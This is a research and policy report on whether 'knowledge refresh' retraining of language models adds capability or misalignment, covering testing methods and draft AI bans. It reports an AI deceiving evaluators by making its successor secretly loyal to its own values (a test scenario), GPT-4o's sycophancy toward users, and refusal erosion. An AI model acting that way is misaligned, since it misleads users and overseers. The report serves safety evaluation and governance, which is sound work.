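Most real updates don't contradict earlier facts. Germany legalised cannabis for adults on 1 April 2024, but it is still true that cannabis was illegal there in 2023. The experiment instead taught the model that the law had failed in parliament, which conflicts with what it had read about the same event. Many pages also report the same real event, along with its causes and consequences, so real news is more like the immersive version than the instructed one, and the immersive version did less harm.

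A refresh is meant in large part to teach a model about events after its training cutoff, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues left these out of their experiment. All the candidate facts they dropped were such events, and the model had no earlier learning about them to overturn. Their theory predicts that training on these facts would cause little misalignment, but they did not test this. The harmless result for the true version doesn't test it either, because the model had already learned those facts.

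They also tested only one training method, LoRA on question-answer pairs, and only Qwen and Gemma models. They did not try training on documents, preference training or updating all the weights, and they note that such methods change a model's beliefs to different degrees.

Edits of single facts are probably the updates most like Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiment. After editing with AlphaEdit, one model usually gave the new answers but mostly judged the same statements to be false, which is close to the state that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues link to misalignment. Yamamoto and Kawahara's method may also produce something close to this state, since its last stage trains a model to prefer the new answer to its own. No one has checked whether either kind of update causes misalignment. The experiment gives developers a good reason to check whether a model treats a new fact as true,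 as well as whether it can repeat it, but it is much weaker evidence that continual pretraining on news does harm.

### Documents about AI

Recent web pages also describe how AI systems behave, and training on these descriptions may lead a model to behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using documents rather than questions and answers. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI.

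The researchers wrote 4,174 questions to measure behaviour, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the system's own values and hide this from evaluators. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers also had language models write thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations, as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories. They set aside the other 1,503 questions to see whether the effect would spread to situations the documents did not cover.

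One of the study's set-ups is close to a refresh. After pretraining, the researchers trained the model on another billion tokens, half from new documents about AI and half replayed from earlier training. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Model | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text, no extra documents | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
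| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Extra documents on badly behaved AI | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Extra documents on well-behaved AI | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |

Identical post-training narrowed the gap between the last two models from 73 points to about 30. The rates changed little when Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on a further 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions.

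Tests of ability would not have shown the worst of these behavioural changes. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI averaged 0.49 over seven standard benchmarks, the same as the model without them. Adding documents about well-behaved AI instead lowered the average by about two points.

The timing also mattered. When the researchers spread documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining, the model was less misaligned after post-training (26.9%) than the ordinary model (34.9%). They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. The same kind of document did harm when it was added at the end, which is when a refresh always happens.

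The form of the text may also matter. In a comparison of documents about good AI behaviour, short, dense descriptions worked far better than long stories with a virtuous AI character. This could mean that news reports and research papers influence models more than science fiction does. However, the dense documents were also closer to the test questions, which may explain the difference instead.

An ordinary refresh would have a weaker effect. Half of the extra tokens in this experiment described AI systems in the same situations that the main questions cover, with about 2,800 documents for each question. The peak learning rate was 0.000225, which is 7.5 times the rate that Öncel and colleagues recommend for learning facts. The experiment also lacked a comparison model trained on a billion extra tokens of neutral text, though the two sets of documents had opposite effects, which shows that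 the content mattered. The effect of removing natural text about AI, which was 14 points before post-training and only about 4 afterwards, is a better guide to the effect of ordinary web pages.

The questions are simple, with two options and no real action to take, and Tice and colleagues did not repeat their pretraining runs because of the cost. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that an update can be purely factual. Training on enough true reports of AI systems deceiving their testers might change how a model behaves.

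### The last text before post-training

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that an update can have an effect that appears only during later training. They made six copies of an early version of OLMo-2-1B, which had trained on 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text. One copy got educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, which Öncel and colleagues also used. Another got safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and criticism of them. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which taught them to refuse harmful requests.

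At that point the web and safety models differed by about one point in refusals, instruction following and general ability, and the safety model was never ahead. Lu and colleagues then gave both the same preference training (DPO), which rewarded helpfulness. Both models began to accept harmful requests they had refused before, but to different extents. The table shows how many percentage points each model's refusal rate fell.

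| Later training and test | After web text | After safety text |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| DPO, BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, XSTest (unsafe requests) | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| DPO, average of the three | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, average | 16.9 | 6.1 |

The last row comes from a separate run in which the models learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both models reached about 59% accuracy, so learning less does not explain why the safety model kept refusing.

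Lu and colleagues' result on training order is the most relevant to a refresh. They trained one model on safety text and then on filtered web text, and another on the same texts in the opposite order. The average loss of refusals was about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 when the web text came last, which is close to the loss in models that had seen only web text. A developer who puts safety text into pretraining and later refreshes the base model on web pages could therefore lose the benefit, and tests straight after SFT would not show the loss.

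However, this worked much less well on a model that had already been trained on more tokens. The same 500 million tokens reduced the loss by 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point reduction varied so much between runs that it may be noise. The main update by Öncel and colleagues, at about 6 billion tokens, would be roughly 0.15% of 4 trillion, a slightly larger share than in the 504-billion-token case. An ordinary refresh of a fully trained model might have a small effect of this kind or none.

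The safety model kept more refusals, but it also refused more harmless requests that merely sounded risky. The two models' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as scored by a separate classifier. Lu and colleagues measured a change in the tendency to refuse, which is only loosely connected to safety.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known update to go wrong in a commercial product combined fresher data with other changes. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

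OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy changed within days. On 29 April, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum. On 2 May, it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which lists changes meant "to better incorporate user feedback, memory, and fresher data, among others". Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the rest.

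Fresher data is therefore one possible cause among several, and probably not the main one. OpenAI points to the update's new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. It believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI does not explain how fresher data could have contributed, or specify whether that data was web text for pretraining or examples for post-training. The 25 April entry in its *Model release notes* covers memory, problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a more proactive style, but does not mention new data.

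The same notes describe an earlier update, on 29 January 2025, that did move GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, from November 2023 to June 2024. The updated model was also better at mathematics, science, programming and understanding images, and it used more emoji. The new data may have caused some of these changes, but OpenAI doesn't separate its effect from that of any other training. Users who notice that a model with a newer cutoff behaves differently can't tell whether the newer data is the cause either.

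OpenAI's tests did not catch the April problem before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

OpenAI is probably the only organisation that could find out how the fresher data affected sycophancy. It says it tests many adjustments independently before combining them, so it may have had a version of the model with the fresher data and no other changes. Testing that version for sycophancy would answer the question, but OpenAI has published no such result.

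## Testing whether an update added capability

OpenAI's release tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o because none of them measured it. A test for added capability can likewise miss a new skill that it doesn't measure. The test also has to show that something did not change, which an ordinary comparison of two scores cannot do.

### What an examiner can inspect

The training text indicates what a refresh was likely to teach, but there is too much of it to read in full. An inspector who reads 3,000 random documents and finds no worked solutions can be 95% confident that fewer than one document in 1,000 contains one. The main update by Öncel and colleagues used about 6 billion tokens, or 6 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. If 1,000 of those documents contained worked solutions, the inspector's sample would miss all of them about 61% of the time. Software can search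 the whole text, but the content screens that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried flagged almost none of the false facts that misaligned their models.

The effect of the text also depends on how the developer trains on it, so an examiner needs the training settings too. When Öncel and colleagues used the highest learning rates, two of their models lost more right answers than they gained, although moderate rates had produced a net gain.

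Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows which weights changed and by how much. This is enough to check a developer's claim that it trained only a LoRA or a pool of memory slots. But the size of the change is a poor guide to its effect, as ROME showed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier findings that models stay very close to their pretrained weights.

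Testing the model before and after the update is the only direct way to measure capability, but it misses any skill the examiner did not think to test.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after an update, and 20% of its answers flip between right and wrong. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the update truly raised the score by 2 points, a significance test at the 5% level would detect the gain only about 29% of the time. The rest of the time, the developer could truthfully report no significant difference. Using fewer questions would make that report more likely.

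An equivalence test requires evidence to support a claim of no change. The examiner fixes a margin m, the largest change that would not matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one against a gain of m or more and one against a loss of m or more. At the 5% level, the update passes if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −m and +m. The six models of Öncel and colleagues passed this kind of test on their average general scores, with an interval from −0.1 to +0.7 points and a margin of one point.

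Developers seldom do this. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined the similar problem of whether a model still works as well after its developer stores the weights with fewer bits. Of 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, none came with a margin stated in advance or with the individual answers behind the claim.

Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons of a compressed model with its original on one test. Most showed no detectable difference but used too few questions to establish equivalence within two points. In 145 comparisons the two scores were equal, but in 128 of those the models got different sets of questions right.

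### How many questions the test needs

If d is the share of answers that flip and the update has no true effect on the score, the number of questions needed is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level. The 1.282 gives an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing, since it allows a 10% chance of failing on each side. If 20% of answers flip and the margin is one point, n is (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.20 / 0.01², or about 17,000 questions, which is more than the 14,042 in MMLU.

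| Answers that flip | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,300 | 1,100 | 170 |
| 10% | 8,600 | 2,100 | 340 |
| 20% | 17,100 | 4,300 | 690 |
| 40% | 34,300 | 8,600 | 1,400 |

Singh's formula has 0.842 in place of 1.282, which would give about 12,400 questions in the example. With that many, an unchanged model would pass only 60% of the time, so Singh's published sample sizes are too small to achieve the stated 80%. But 12,400 questions are enough if a rule restricts only added capability, because the examiner can then ignore losses and use a single one-sided test to rule out a gain of a point or more.

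A flip rate of 20% is realistic for a refresh. When Öncel and colleagues updated OLMo2-7B, 18% of its answers to newer multiple-choice questions flipped, as did 38% of its answers to newer true/false questions. The typical rate in Singh's collection was 12%.

A test will usually need more questions than the formula gives. If the update truly raises the score by half a point, showing that the gain is below one point takes about 49,000 questions. Testing several skills also requires more questions per skill. If ten separate tests each have an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model, and their results are independent, the model will pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that 11% to 80% takes about 31,000 questions per skill.

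The two versions also need the same prompts and scoring. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 23% to 57%.

Asking each question only once gives noisy results when a model picks its words partly at random. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2,000 exam questions ten times each. The overall score rose only from 37.0% to 38.6%, but performance reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worsened on 10.3%. The newer model did better in economics, law and psychology but worse in physics. A single run with the randomness switched off missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it did show were not reliable.

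Cacioli's threshold is too lenient because it counts a question as changed when the number of right answers out of ten changes by at least two. A question that both versions of the model get right half the time would cross that threshold by chance in about half of all comparisons. But the median changed question moved by five answers out of ten, which seldom happens by chance. Many of the changes must therefore have been real.

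### Which earlier model to compare with

Twelve monthly updates that each raise a score by 0.9 points all stay within a one-point limit, but together they add 10.8 points in a year. A proper equivalence test makes this kind of accumulation less likely but doesn't prevent it. With 17,000 questions and the same flip rate, an update with a true gain of 0.9 points would pass only about 9% of the time. An update with a true gain of 0.2 points would usually pass, and twelve of those add 2.4 points. Evaluators therefore also need to compare each update with a fixed reference, such as the model as first released.

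Medical regulators use the term bio-creep for the gradual decline in standards that occurs if each new drug may be slightly worse than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this problem for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They tracked sensitivity (the share of ill patients that the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people that it clears), with a margin of five points for each. Each new version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, switching measures each time, so two updates lowered both by 1.25 points.

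When the simulated regulator compared each version only with the last approved one, both measures declined steadily. In another simulation, the software improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. Comparing only with the first version failed there because later versions could lose everything gained since the start and still pass. Comparing each version with every previously approved version worked in both simulations.

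Feng and colleagues designed their solution to guard against decline, and it works less well for limiting gains. If one refresh damaged a model's arithmetic, limiting gains over every earlier version would stop the next refresh from repairing it, while limiting gains over a fixed reference would allow the repair. Comparing each update with the previous version still helps identify which update caused a gain.

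Repeated testing also raises the chance that at least one update passes by luck. At the 5% level, an update whose true gain is exactly at the limit passes one time in 20, so a developer who trained 14 such versions and tested each on fresh questions would probably get at least one through. Feng and colleagues handle this by limiting the expected number of wrong approvals over a whole series of updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees hold only while the data stay the same, which is a reason to draw questions from a stable source rather than from each month's news.

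The test has to stay fixed along with the reference. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time of time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. Because such changes can make an old score unsafe as a reference, the examiner needs to run the old model again beside the new one.

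### Separating new facts from new skills

A model can score higher on general benchmarks such as MMLU by knowing more chemistry as well as by reasoning better about it. A successful refresh could therefore raise the score without adding any skill, and the gap between the updated model's score and the fixed reference's would grow as the reference went out of date.

Tasks set in an invented world, such as the renamed one in *SynthWorlds*, remove most of this effect because recent facts don't help there. Suppose an update raises a model's score from 50 to 56 on tasks about real people and places, and from 38 to 39 on the same tasks with invented names. Roughly one point of the six-point gain then comes from skill and the other five from knowledge. This split is approximate because facts and skill can reinforce each other.

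Puzzles need even less knowledge. *NOLLI* (2026) is a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, including ciphers and Minesweeper, with adjustable difficulty. A program generates at least some of them from random seeds, so an examiner could make thousands that no web page contains. *NOLLI* also reports an equivalence test between the two languages. All 12 models that scored above the floor performed equivalently within a margin of ten points, although significance tests found a real difference of up to 4.8 points in four of them. A statistically detectable difference can be too small to matter, but a ten-point margin would be far too wide for testing a monthly refresh.

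Knowledge-free tests miss abilities that depend on real knowledge. If a refresh gave O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models the biology they lacked, the models could still show no gain on any puzzle or invented-world test. For dangerous subjects, examiners therefore also need tests on real material, where a higher score matters whether it comes from facts or skill.

### Easy tests and hidden abilities

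A test can also show no change because its questions are too easy or too hard. In Cacioli's experiment, the older Llama model got 524 of the 2,000 questions right all ten times, so those questions could not show an improvement. It got another 906 wrong every time, and a real improvement may not yet produce a right answer on questions that hard.

Easy questions also make an equivalence test easier to pass, because few answers change between right and wrong after the update. If only 2% change, about 1,700 questions are enough for a one-point margin. A developer could therefore meet the statistical standard with a test that had almost no chance of detecting a gain. Questions that the old model gets right about half the time are more informative, though they require a larger test.

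Many tests are now too easy for the strongest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones.

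Long tasks take a lot of work to write and check, so nobody is likely to have 17,000 of them. With 200 tasks and a flip rate of 20%, the smallest margin an examiner could use is about nine points.

Skills that involve judgement are even harder to test. Newsroom America also reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. If an update improved a model's designs from very poor to nearly useful, its score would still be zero.

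A model may also have an ability that a plain question does not reveal. Documentation revealed such an ability in *NovelAPIBench*, as did written-out reasoning in Yang and colleagues' mathematics tests. A score is therefore a lower limit on what a model can do, and users have much longer than an examiner to find better prompts and tools.

A test may miss a new skill that appears only when the model has tools the examiner did not provide. A higher score can also reflect an old ability that the update made easier to bring out, as probably happened when Gemma-3-1B, trained at a high learning rate, learned to handle the test format.

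To test whether an update taught a model a new ability or brought out one it already had, evaluators could give the old and new versions the same help, including a few hundred steps of training on worked examples. If the performance gap closes, the old version probably already had the ability. If the gap remains, the update more likely taught something new. The help has to be equal but not perfect, though an untried technique might work only on the new version.

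### Comparing two versions from the inside

Model diffing compares the internal states of two versions of a model as well as their answers, so it could reveal a change that nobody thought to test for. The simplest method runs both versions on the same text and subtracts one set of hidden states from the other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that training on a narrow subject is easy to identify from these differences.

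The same paper describes a method by Aranguri and McGrath (2025) that brings out rare behaviour by exaggerating the difference between two models' outputs. For each possible next token, the method adds a multiple of the change in score between the old and new models to the new model's score. Suppose the probability of a token that starts a harmful answer rose from 0.1% in the old model to 1% in the new one. Adding the change once more raises it to about 9%, so the behaviour should appear within a few dozen samples instead of hundreds.

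A crosscoder looks for the concepts that differ. It is a small network trained to rebuild the hidden states of both versions from one shared list of features:

h_old ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ · uⱼ and h_new ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ · vⱼ

Here fⱼ is the strength of feature j on a given token, and uⱼ and vⱼ are the directions that represent the feature in the old and new models. If uⱼ is close to zero and vⱼ is not, the feature appears to be new. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applied this method to pairs of unrelated models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of hidden states. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most. The researchers then strengthened or weakened the relevant features to check that they affected behaviour.

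Crosscoders can make an old ability look new. Training pushes them to use as few features as possible, and *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that this can shrink uⱼ to zero even when the old model used the feature.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the crosscoder to narrow fine-tuning. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on, and argues that working directly on the difference between hidden states may suit this task better than a crosscoder.

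A refresh on web pages is a much broader change than a backdoor or training on a single subject. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* says it is unclear whether earlier methods would work on the kinds of fine-tuning that large models actually undergo. Even a perfect list of new features would need interpretation, because a successful refresh should create features for new people and events. A skill could also improve without any new feature, if the model made better use of its old ones. For now, these methods are more useful for suggesting what to test than for certifying that an update added only facts.

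## How a ban could define and exempt a refresh

Tests can show what an update changed, but a law must specify in advance which updates it allows and who must prove that an update qualifies. None of the proposals below, as published or summarised, mentions knowledge refreshes. Many refreshes would still be legal under them, because they use too little computation to reach a limit or because the ban covers only changes an AI system makes to itself. A ban on all changes to released models would need an explicit exemption for them. Every way of writing that exemption lets in some new skills, and most also block some harmless updates.

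### What a draft treaty would allow

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft of a ban. The treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, would stop countries from building AI that far exceeds human abilities. A similar earlier draft is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

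Both drafts define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, whether by gradients or by another search or learning method. That covers continual pretraining, LoRA and the training of memory slots. It probably covers knowledge editing too, since ROME and MEMIT use gradient descent to find the new values. Adding documents to a retrieval system changes no parameters, so it is not a training run. The definitions in *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also exclude prompting from the "methods used to create frontier models", because it doesn't change the trained model.

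The treaty defines "post-training" more broadly than researchers do, as any training run after pretraining, plus any training on a model that existed before the treaty took effect. Next-token training on last month's news would therefore count as post-training. The limits are measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), a count of arithmetic steps. The earlier limits come from *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies.

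| Size of the later training run | Earlier draft | Newer draft |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report in advance; silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless the agency extends the period | Report in advance; US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. For larger runs, the newer draft also limits developers to training techniques on an approved list and requires them to report all their code and data. A company that refreshed a large model every month would need two governments to sign each time.

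Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit for later training because many models above the treaty's limit for a new model, 10²⁴ FLOP, already exist. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 of them by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so governments can't prevent people from using them, but they can prevent large modifications.

A refresh above the limit would need a carve-out. Both drafts allow carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the treaty's agency considers safe. The earlier draft requires a two-thirds vote of the treaty's Executive Council to grant one. Under the newer draft, the agency can grant one itself, but any council member can veto it.

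A knowledge refresh could qualify as one of the "other activities", though the drafters probably had narrower systems in mind. MIRI's *Summary* of the newer draft describes the carve-outs as covering specialised runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes. The clause describes exceptions to the 10²⁴ limit on new training and easier approval for runs below that limit, but does not mention the 10²³ limit on later training.

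The treaty could also restrict research on better refreshes. Article VIII of the earlier draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers any improvement to frontier training methods that raises capability or efficiency, and it counts data curation among those methods. A more efficient way to update a model on recent events would fall under it. According to MIRI's summary, the newer draft covers training methods for general-purpose systems only if they would significantly increase capability towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation it needs. Under that wording, most research on refreshes would probably remain legal.

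### How much computation a refresh uses

A standard estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses about two operations per weight to make its prediction and about four to work out how the weights should change. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the weights that the model uses for each token.

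The next table applies the formula to three updates, then applies the newer draft's limits to the results. It assumes that each model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Weights | New tokens | Computation | Share of original training | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 6 billion | 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.04% | Free |
| 70 billion | 40 billion | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP | 0.27% | Needs approval |
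| 400 billion | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.67% | Banned |

The first row matches the main update that Öncel and colleagues ran on their largest model. A developer could repeat that update 34 times before the total reached 10²² FLOP. The developer could train the 400-billion-weight model on only about 4 billion tokens without approval, and on about 42 billion with it.

The treaty's limits apply to each run, and neither its definitions nor its article on training has a rule for adding runs together. Suppose the largest model were trained on 40 billion new tokens every month. Each run would use 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, just under the limit, but a year of these runs would use 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the treaty allows for training a new model from scratch. The inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but a clear limit on the total would be better.

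### Bans on self-improving AI

US Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban any model that repeatedly improves itself or alters its own main goals, containment or off-switch, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. An ordinary refresh would seem to fall outside this ban when a company's staff choose the new pages and run the training, because the model isn't modifying itself. But the same agency would also license the training and deployment of models, so a refresh might still need its permission.

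The line is less clear when AI does part of the work. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained a model partly on another model's paraphrases and on its own answers, though people still chose the articles and started the training. A system that gathered news, trained itself on it and deployed the new version without anyone's approval would be improving itself in a fairly literal sense, even if it learned only facts.

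The Office of Rep. George Whitesides, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which could help draw this line. The bill defines the problem as AI systems autonomously researching and developing later models. It would monitor this rather than ban it, and would let federal evaluators request figures on how much development work companies complete without human review. A ban could use the same idea by exempting a refresh only if a named person approved the data, the training settings and the release. That would keep an exempt refresh from being self-improvement, but it would not stop a person from approving an update that adds skills.

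Other proposals don't depend on who makes the change. The U.S. House *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Representative Brad Sherman, lists "recursively self-improving AI" among the signs of ambition in an AI process, along with hacking and deception. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would ban any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. If a short refresh would bring a model up to that standard, the act would arguably ban the model before anyone refreshes it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) used similar wording for models that pose serious risks, according to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

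Sanders and Casar would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new regulator has written its rules. Neither their summary nor the announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, defines the term. Of the US proposals, this one most needs a clause about refreshes, because further training of an advanced model is development in any ordinary sense of the word.

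### When a changed model counts as a new one

A ban on modifying released models has to define when a new version is a modified old model rather than a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) already give a broad definition. They start a model's lifecycle at its large pretraining run and count everything the provider does to it after that, before or after release, as part of the same model. In the Commission's view, a refresh therefore never creates a new model, but the provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the lifecycle and, for the most advanced models, keep assessing the risks.

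Under this definition, a developer could not avoid a ban by renaming the refreshed model, but it could still train a replacement from random weights, as OpenAI says it did for GPT-6 Astra. A ban that covered only modifications would therefore encourage companies to replace their models, which usually adds far more skill than refreshing them.

The Commission applies a different rule when a company modifies someone else's model. The company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model that trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means training on about 5 trillion more. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for the most advanced models is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 14 times as much as the largest update in the table above. The Commission's *General FAQ* says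 that most modifications will fall below the threshold and that the guidelines are not legally binding.

The same update can therefore be illegal under MIRI's treaty and too small to matter under the Commission's criterion. The Commission's criterion determines who must write the documentation and assess the risks, so a mistake puts those duties on the wrong company. The treaty is meant to prevent a catastrophe, and its drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous.

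California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law's definitions, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, do not specify how large a change has to be. They set the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Repeated refreshes could eventually bring a smaller model under the law, but the 400-billion-weight model in the table would need 267 of them if it got the same refresh every year.

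Under SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model would have created another covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The largest refresh in the table uses less than 1% of that compute.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, is unclear about whether a refresh counts as a substantial modification. It defines the term as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. New knowledge in the weights doesn't obviously fit. But the bill's definition of a frontier model lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside any "other substantial modification", which implies that both are substantial modifications. A new official in the Commerce Department would have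 180 days to write criteria. If a refresh met them, the developer would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks before or when it deployed the new version, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. For a company that updates its model monthly, the most important detail is whether each refreshed version would count as a new release.

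Regulators of medical software handle repeated changes more practically. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future modifications, their possible effects, and how the manufacturer will develop and test them. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, changes that follow it need no new application. Similarly, under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

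A language model developer could likewise specify the news sources, the training settings, the tests and the results that would stop a release. But while a few numbers can describe the performance of a program that only detects a disease in scans, a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so its developer could follow every step of the plan and still miss a new skill.

### Five draft exemptions

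Suppose a law bans any change to the weights of a released model or to anything else that was trained along with them. It also adopts the Commission's broad definition of a model, so that a new name doesn't help. An exemption for refreshes could depend on any of these conditions:

| Basis | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Data | The new training text contains only dated statements about the world, with no instructions, worked solutions or program code. |
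| Training method | The developer uses only next-token training, with no rewards or preferences. |
| Compute | All training since release adds up to less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. |
| Place | Only a separate store of facts changes. |
| Measured result | Tests fixed in advance rule out a gain of one point or more over the released model on every listed skill. |

### Limiting the data

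Good evidence from programming supports the data rule. The models that Liu, Pandit and colleagues trained learned to use changed functions from solved problems but hardly at all from descriptions, so a law that excluded worked examples would have blocked most of the gain. An inspector can also apply the rule before training begins, which can prevent a model from learning a forbidden skill.

The rule would still allow text that is factual and dangerous. A published description of a software vulnerability and a report of how a laboratory altered a virus are both dated statements about the world. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text could already reason about biology and mainly lacked the information. The rule would also allow accurate news about AI systems that deceive their developers, and training on that news might affect how a model behaves.

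A ban on training material that teaches skills would forbid much of what makes a refresh work. Developers couldn't replay old web pages with explanations and worked examples, which probably protect a model's existing skills. The question-and-answer training in Yamamoto and Kawahara's method might also be forbidden, because it teaches a model how to answer as well as what to answer. A law could permit replay of documents from the original training data, since the model has already learned from them, but repeating old mathematics could still improve a skill the model had only partly acquired.

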